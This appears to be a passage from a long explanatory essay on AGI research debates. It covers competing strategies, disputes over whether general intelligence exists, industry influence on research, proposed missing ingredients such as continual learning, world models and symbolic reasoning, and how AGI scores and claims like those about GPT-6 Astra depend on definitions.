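Even researchers with the same target can disagree about what to build first. Wang describes three strategies. In a hybrid strategy, researchers develop the functions separately and connect them later. In an integrated strategy, they design the overall architecture first and then build modules to fit it. In a unified strategy, they start from a single technique and extend it.

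The robot in the cup example has trouble with uncertainty because its makers chose the hybrid strategy. If ten separately designed modules all exchange information directly, 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2) may need a translator. In an integrated design, all ten could use one shared format, which needs only ten connections, but the designers have to choose a format that suits vision, language and movement before they know what each requires. A unified system avoids the problem by having no separate modules, but its makers are betting that one technique can do everything.

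For the integrated strategy, Wang cites Allen Newell's 1973 paper *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*. Newell, who had helped create the General Problem Solver, was commenting on a set of papers in experimental psychology. He admired each paper but doubted that their results would ever combine into a theory of the mind. Psychologists would discover a phenomenon and then test an either-or question about it, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell listed 59 phenomena and two dozen such questions. He expected another thirty years of this work to lengthen the lists without producing a theory.

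Newell suggested that psychologists build complete models, which specify every step between seeing the question and giving the answer. Alternatively, they could take one complex task, such as chess, and analyze it completely. Or they could write a single program that performed many of the standard experimental tasks, so that an assumption made for convenience in one task would cause visible problems in another. Newell and his colleagues later took this last approach in Soar, an architecture meant to support all kinds of thinking.

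His argument also applies to AI. A field with one benchmark for memory, one for planning and one for vision can improve every score without learning how a system should combine them. Newell still thought chess was a good narrow problem if researchers studied the whole of it, which is close to what McCarthy wanted and very far from Lighthill's view of chess.

So far, the unified strategy has produced the broadest systems, though with neural networks rather than the kind of logic Wang had in mind. Developers have extended the same kind of network from text to pictures, sound and robot control. But agents also depend on parts that people design around the model, such as stores of notes, tools and rules for when to check an answer. The harness had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's game scores, which suggests that architecture can still matter a great deal.

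#### A roadmap based on childhood

AGI researchers also tried to agree on a common route. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee, draws on developmental psychology to lay out a range of abilities, including perception, memory, social interaction and reasoning. It then proposes seven scenarios as milestones. In one, a robot or a simulated child takes part in a preschool. Others involve going through school, reading comprehension, and the video-game and coffee tests that Goertzel and Wigmore discussed.

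Using several scenarios was partly a compromise between people with different designs, but it also makes success harder to fake with a single narrow program.

Since then, AI has not progressed in the order that children develop. In line with Moravec's paradox, language models passed university examinations before robots could do what a preschool child does. This weakens the case that AI must first acquire a small child's skills as a foundation, though it doesn't refute the roadmap, which didn't commit anyone to a single route. Those skills may still be core to a goal that includes physical work, but reading and mathematics did not depend on them in AI the way they seem to in people.

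### Whether general intelligence is the right goal

All these plans assume that general intelligence exists. In December 2025 Yann LeCun said in an interview that it doesn't, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said the brain is general in the sense that, given enough time, memory and data, a system with its design could learn anything a computer can compute.

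LeCun answered with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Treat each as on or off, and think of a visual task as a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern. With two fibres there are four patterns and 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. With a million fibres the number of rules is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}$$

The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits describe each of them, there are at most

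$$2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$$

different brains, so people could learn only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't separate people from narrow machines. Nearly all those rules are arbitrary lists of answers with no discoverable pattern, and no physical system could store even one of them, so a person and a chess program both count as extremely specialised. Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault. A very simple computer with unlimited memory can also compute anything computable, but nobody would call it intelligent. It is more useful to ask how quickly a system can learn the kinds of task that actually occur, and which of those tasks somebody cares about. LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that practical efficiency matters as well as theoretical power.

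The choice of words still affects research. Someone who thinks human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities will look for the ones machines lack, while someone who thinks it comes from one general learning ability will try to improve that ability and expect the others to follow.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people can define AGI in various ways, but argue that the field shouldn't organise itself around it. Their 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes six traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because they expect it to be able to do everything. They also object that definitions of AGI contain value judgements presented as technical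 ones. The decision by Hendrycks and colleagues to leave motor skills out of their definition is an example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more kinds of people help choose them.

The advice to be specific is sound. The 1973 argument went badly partly because people judged the same research by unstated and incompatible aims. But a vague, ambitious goal can also be useful. GPT-3 was worse than a specialised system at answering people's search questions, and a company with only that goal might reasonably have dropped it. OpenAI kept enlarging such models partly because it wanted AGI. One success doesn't show that AGI is a good guiding goal in general, since nobody has counted the projects that went wrong pursuing it.

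### Money, data and hardware

Researchers don't choose problems by philosophy alone. Several studies have tried to measure what else influences them.

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers on a large public archive. One way they measured diversity takes into account how different the topics are as well as how evenly the papers are spread:

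$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i* and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two topics. If half the papers are about neural networks for images and half about neural networks for text, and the distance between these is 0.2, the diversity is 0.1. If the halves are neural networks and logic, at a distance of 0.8, it is 0.4. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than papers from universities, leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computation, and had more influence on later work.

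A field can narrow without getting worse. Researchers moved to deep learning largely because it worked, and spreading effort evenly over good and bad ideas would waste most of it. But they may stop exploring too early. The study doesn't show whether they did, because it measures what people wrote about, not what the neglected topics would have yielded.

Datasets have a similar effect. Bernard Koch and colleagues reported in 2021 that, within most areas of machine learning, researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, often ones built for a different task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they recorded. A popular dataset lets researchers compare results, which AGI researchers have often been unable to do, but it also makes some problems much easier to publish on than others. For example, labelled photographs are little help to a researcher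 who thinks the core problem is remembering what happened last month.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, wrote that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had its central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were badly suited to them. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the multiplications a neural network needs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

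This complicates Sutton's lesson that methods that can use more computation eventually do better. Which methods can use it depends partly on what chips are available, and companies now design chips for neural networks. A program that follows chains of logical rules accesses memory irregularly, so it gains much less from them. The poor results of such programs may therefore be due to unsuitable hardware as well as flaws in the approach. But their results were also weak for several decades before graphics chips became important, which suggests that hardware isn't the whole explanation.

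The cost of large models has also moved decisions from universities to companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most-cited papers, so they still influence ideas.

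A company has good reasons to prefer problems whose solutions it can sell, much as Lighthill preferred problems close to an application. A university group that thinks a different problem is core can publish its argument and test it on a small model. If others reply that the problem will disappear in a larger model, the group usually can't afford to train one to find out.

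## The problems now named as missing

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of the researchers who answered on AGI said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey was part of the work for a report that a panel prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

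The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. University researchers also benefit somewhat if progress requires new ideas and not just bigger models. Models that reason at length before answering were only just appearing at the time, so respondents could have differed on whether to count them as a current approach or a new one.

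According to The Decoder, the panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a structured memory of events. Researchers who think something is missing disagree about which gap is the core one.

### Continual learning and long-term memory

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from one's own work while retaining older skills, as new employees usually do in their first months. Language models mostly lack it because their weights stay fixed during use. They rely instead on saved notes and on their context, the text a model can take into account at once.

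Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast, and he thought he had trouble getting humanlike work out of them because the models lack certain abilities. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away, and the next one has only the teacher's written instructions to learn from. In an interview with Patel that September, Sutton went further, arguing that an agent that learned continually would need no separate training phase. He also thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

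Training a model on each day's work can damage its older skills, and a network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell two ImageNet categories apart, then another pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. In one version, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The team largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the problem and the remedy may not be the same in a large language model.

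Longer contexts and saved notes may make the problem less important. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour fills a million-token context in 20 hours, while six months of full-time work comes to about 50 million tokens. Notes can compress this well when the lesson is easy to put into words, such as which format a client prefers. They work less well for skills such as judging which of ten drafts will please an audience. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points and expected them to slow progress less.

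Even some optimists have named this gap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model generally intelligent but said it lacked something quite important, the ability to learn continuously as people used it. A year later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that the first model from Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, updates its weights while in use.

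Patel expected claims of this kind. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, as GPT-3 was for learning from examples in the context, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also discusses the practice environments that companies pay for to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. It argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. This argument omits a middle case, in which advance training covers so much common office work that such models transform the economy without being AGI.

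A long trial in one job would help settle the matter. An employer could give the same job for six months to a person new to it, a model that relies on notes, and a model that also updates its weights. If the model with notes improved as much as the person, Patel would be wrong about the bottleneck. If only the model that updates its weights did, and it kept its old skills, he would be right that the problem was core, but it would already be largely solved.

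### Learning from few examples

Sutskever considers a different problem the most fundamental. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He meant both that models need far more data than people do and that it is harder to teach them what one wants. A researcher can mentor a student by showing code and talking through ideas, without designing a reward for every lesson.

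Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a common estimate is that a 13-year-old has heard at most 100 million words. The ratio is about 150,000 to one, although the model also covers far more subjects.

Evolution could explain some of the human advantage. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours already has excellent vision. But evolution had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming, and people learn those efficiently too, so he infers that humans have a better general method of learning. This argument is good but not conclusive. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, so abilities that evolved for other purposes may help more than he allows.

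Sutskever uses the same weakness to explain why models do well on hard tests and then blunder in use. A programming model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He compares models to a student who practises contest programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose training problems that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. One user's impression from December 2026 fits this explanation. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

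The best evidence against Sutskever's view is GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar games, though he could reply that the model had first trained on a vast amount of other material.

Chollet has changed his forecasts in response to results. In June 2024 he told Patel that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. After o3's success on his puzzles that December, he called it a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from about ten years to five. Sutskever, by contrast, became less optimistic. In March 2023 he argued that next-word prediction could take a model past human performance, but by 2025 he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

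He wouldn't tell Patel what his alternative was because, he said, companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. Outsiders therefore can't evaluate it. Investors have still funded the search for new ideas. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research companies, including SSI, that had raised $23 billion in two years. This shows that investors think new ideas may be valuable, but it isn't much evidence that AGI requires them.

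Researchers could test Sutskever's claim by inventing a programming language after a model's training ends, giving the model and some human programmers the same manual and twenty worked examples, and counting how much practice each needs to write reliable programs. The language would have to be strange enough that knowing Python or Lisp helped little. If models matched people on many such languages, better generalisation would no longer be a convincing candidate for what they lack.

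### Models of the physical world

A world model lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. A person uses one to foresee that pulling the bottom plate from a stack will make the others crash. LeCun thinks language models have only a shallow version, because most knowledge of this kind never appears in text. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds world models.

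He supports this with a calculation about a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Allowing two million optic nerve fibres and ten bytes a second for each, the child has received

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\times10\approx1.2\times10^{15}$$

bytes through the eyes, more than 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that he assumed for a large language model. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive. Children who are born blind also develop ordinary general intelligence, so visual data in bulk can't be essential, although blind children still touch things and move around.

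LeCun doesn't want a system to predict every pixel of a video, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and rarely matter. His design, called JEPA, uses a network *E* to summarise the present frames *x* and later frames *y*. A second network *P* predicts the later summary from the present one and an action *a*. Training reduces the error

$$\big\|P(E(x),a)-E(y)\big\|^2$$

If the networks gave every scene the same summary, the error would be zero but the summaries would be useless, so the training procedure has to prevent this.

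In June 2025 Meta tested a version called V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, a robot arm used the model to predict the results of many possible movements, then made the movement whose predicted summary was closest to the summary of the picture. In laboratories that weren't in the training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is a useful result from very little robot data, but the tasks were simple. The household policy π0.5 also worked in homes it hadn't been trained in, and it was built from a model trained on language and images, so it may not be necessary to abandon language models.

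Experiments suggest that a sequence-predicting network can learn the state of a small world from text-like data, but can also predict well without learning the rule behind the data. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. But when they trained it further to output the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law they seemed to follow changed with the sample of solar systems.

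The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI holds that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume readers share, and that an agent can learn this knowledge only by interacting with the world. Language models' success with everyday questions is evidence against the strong form of that claim. The chapter also allows that a body is not strictly necessary for learning and testing causal models.

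A direct comparison could settle more than arguments about childhood. Two teams would train robots on the same recordings with the same amount of computation, one using a JEPA-style world model and the other extending a language model. They would then test the robots in houses that were not used in training. If LeCun is right, the advantage of the robot with the world model should grow as the jobs become longer and the objects less familiar.

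### Symbols and reliable reasoning

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that intelligence needs explicit symbols and rules. A rule such as "if A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C" works for any A, B and C, including new ones. He thinks neural networks only approximate such rules, and he wants systems that combine them with symbolic methods.

In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It isn't obvious how to count a system's techniques, so the result mainly shows that symbolic AI still has a lot of support.

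Marcus emphasized an experiment that Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs but almost always failed with ten or more, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

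Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly would finish only about 36% of the time, so the failure might reflect occasional slips more than ignorance of the rule. Alex Lawsen, a critic of the study, argued that the models had also run into limits on answer length. Models could write a program that printed the solution for 15 discs when he asked for one. The researchers had also marked the models wrong on cases of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution.

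Marcus counts a model that writes and runs a program as support for his view, because the program is symbolic. He has a good case on that point, and theorem provers that check every step in Lean are another example. But symbolic structure is then a strange candidate for a missing idea, since programming languages have existed for decades and models already use them. Reasoning that nobody has put in formal terms remains difficult, such as applying a benefits rule to a family the rule's drafters never imagined.

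Researchers could teach a network a procedure on short problems, then test it without tools on problems a hundred times longer. If accuracy at each step stayed near 100%, Marcus's claim about networks would look wrong. They could also test models with tools on long sets of rules written in ordinary language, with exceptions. Persistent errors would suggest that access to a programming language isn't enough.

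### Learning from the system's own experience

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued that systems trained on human data can imitate what people know but will struggle to go beyond it, and that useful human data will soon run out in fields such as mathematics and coding. As an alternative, they proposed agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from what happens. Learning from experience overlaps with continual learning, but a system can do either without the other. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and stopped learning when training ended, and a model could in principle update itself every night using only human textbooks.

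They argue that rewards should come from the environment rather than from a person's prior judgement of an answer. For a user who wants to get fitter, the agent might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination if the user is unhappy with the results. Their main example of success was AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs supplied by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

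Evidence from language models is encouraging where a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although R1-Zero had started from a model trained on human text.

Such training may bring out abilities a model already has. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

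$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% makes it far more useful but hasn't taught it to solve a new problem. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions solved more problems when given enough attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA then trained a model for longer on more varied problems, and it solved some that the original had failed on every attempt. The limit Yue's team found seems to depend partly on the training.

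Sutskever suggested wider use of a value function, which estimates the chance of success from the present position, so that a model can learn before it reaches the reward at the end of a long task. If a step lowers the estimate from 60% to 20%, training can penalise that step by 0.4 immediately, just as a chess player knows at once that losing a queen was bad. He expects this to speed up learning but doesn't consider it fundamental, because he thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without it.

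An agent would strongly support Silver and Sutton's argument if it became expert in a field with slow, noisy results, such as running a greenhouse, and outperformed a model that had read everything people had written about that field. Games and formal proofs can't provide this evidence because their rewards are fast and exact.

### The view that no new core idea is needed

Leaders of some of the largest AI companies have long suggested that current methods might be enough for AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense of the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AGI "could come as early as 2026". Fortune noted that such predictions help justify enormous spending on computers.

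Amodei gave Patel a fuller argument in February 2026. He thought pre-training, reinforcement learning and contexts of a million tokens might together be enough without a separate solution to continual learning. He argued that models learn a great deal in advance, and that a long context can hold what a person might take days to read. He also said that reinforcement learning was improving with more computation as steadily as pre-training had. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate most office work if companies collected enough of the right data. The essay Patel published the month after that conversation was partly a reply to such claims.

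The steady gains in pre-training follow a simple pattern. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss fell with the computation *C* used in training approximately as

$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

A hundredfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. Companies can plan an investment around a result this predictable, which Sutskever thinks is why they liked it. But the formula doesn't predict which abilities a 21% lower loss will bring, so it isn't strong evidence for either Amodei's confidence or Sutskever's doubt.

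Supporters of this view can also point to past objections that failed. Critics once said deep learning could not answer common-sense questions, learn from a few examples or do difficult mathematics, and models improved at all three without the redesign the critics had called for. The tasks that agents can complete have also been getting longer for years. Someone who gave up on language models because of one of these weaknesses would usually have done so too early.

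Much depends on what counts as a new idea, though. Training models to reason at length can be seen as either an extension of existing reinforcement learning or one of the breakthroughs that sceptics had asked for. Hassabis said in December 2025 that companies must push current methods as far as they will go, and that these would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected, however, that one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer would be needed. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that the remaining problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult".

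If the view that no new idea is needed is right, agents should get steadily better at learning a job, along with their other abilities, as companies multiply training and context length. The view would be wrong if that ability stayed flat. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an improvement required a new idea, because companies no longer publish most changes to their training methods. A model that learns well in 2027 might rely on an idea known only to its makers.

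### Ten abilities and their weights

*A Definition of AGI* tries to turn the argument into a measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of statistical studies of human test scores. The paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

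| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 in just over two years, which fits the view that current methods will close the gaps. The memory storage score stayed at zero, which fits Patel's view. The paper compares a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, and it warns that long contexts can hide the lack of lasting memory.

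Equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but they are a choice, and the total depends on them. GPT-5 averaged 63.3% on the nine abilities other than memory storage. If memory storage has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, its total is

$$(1-w)\times63.3\%$$

Giving continual learning a weight of 10% produces a total of 57%. Someone who thinks saved notes are a good enough substitute for it could set the weight to zero and get 63%, while someone who thinks it is half of intelligence would set the weight to 50% and get 32%. The model is the same in each case, so the total mostly reflects which problems the person setting the weights already believed were core.

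The choice of abilities also affects the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with McGrew's list of sixteen broad human abilities, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including touch, smell and bodily movement. If those six counted equally with the ten and a text-based model scored zero on all of them, GPT-5's 57% would fall to about 36%.

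An ordinary average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an average that penalises uneven scores, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. The separate scores are therefore more useful than any total, because a reader can see the gap in memory without first agreeing on how much it matters.

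### The claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he based this on the fact that models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century and were also useful in the economy and in people's personal lives. OpenAI also said Astra could fill out tax returns, order food, and do in under three minutes a job search that would take a person five hours.

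Together, these impressive abilities answer the old complaint that a system can do only one thing. But OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A solved theorem and a fast job search don't establish that Astra meets this definition, because they don't cover most occupations or show how often it can finish a job unsupervised. Brockman also said only that the claim was not unreasonable, not that Astra had met the definition.

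Days before the release, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. The choice of definition could decide whether a model counts as AGI. A model that had full marks for nine of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test but stored no new memories would score 90% and fall short of AGI by their definition. It might still do most economically valuable work and so qualify by OpenAI's. Sutskever would reject both standards, since he thinks a person isn't an AGI if the term means having every skill in advance. He aims for a mind like a very able 15-year-old's, which knows little at first but can learn any job.
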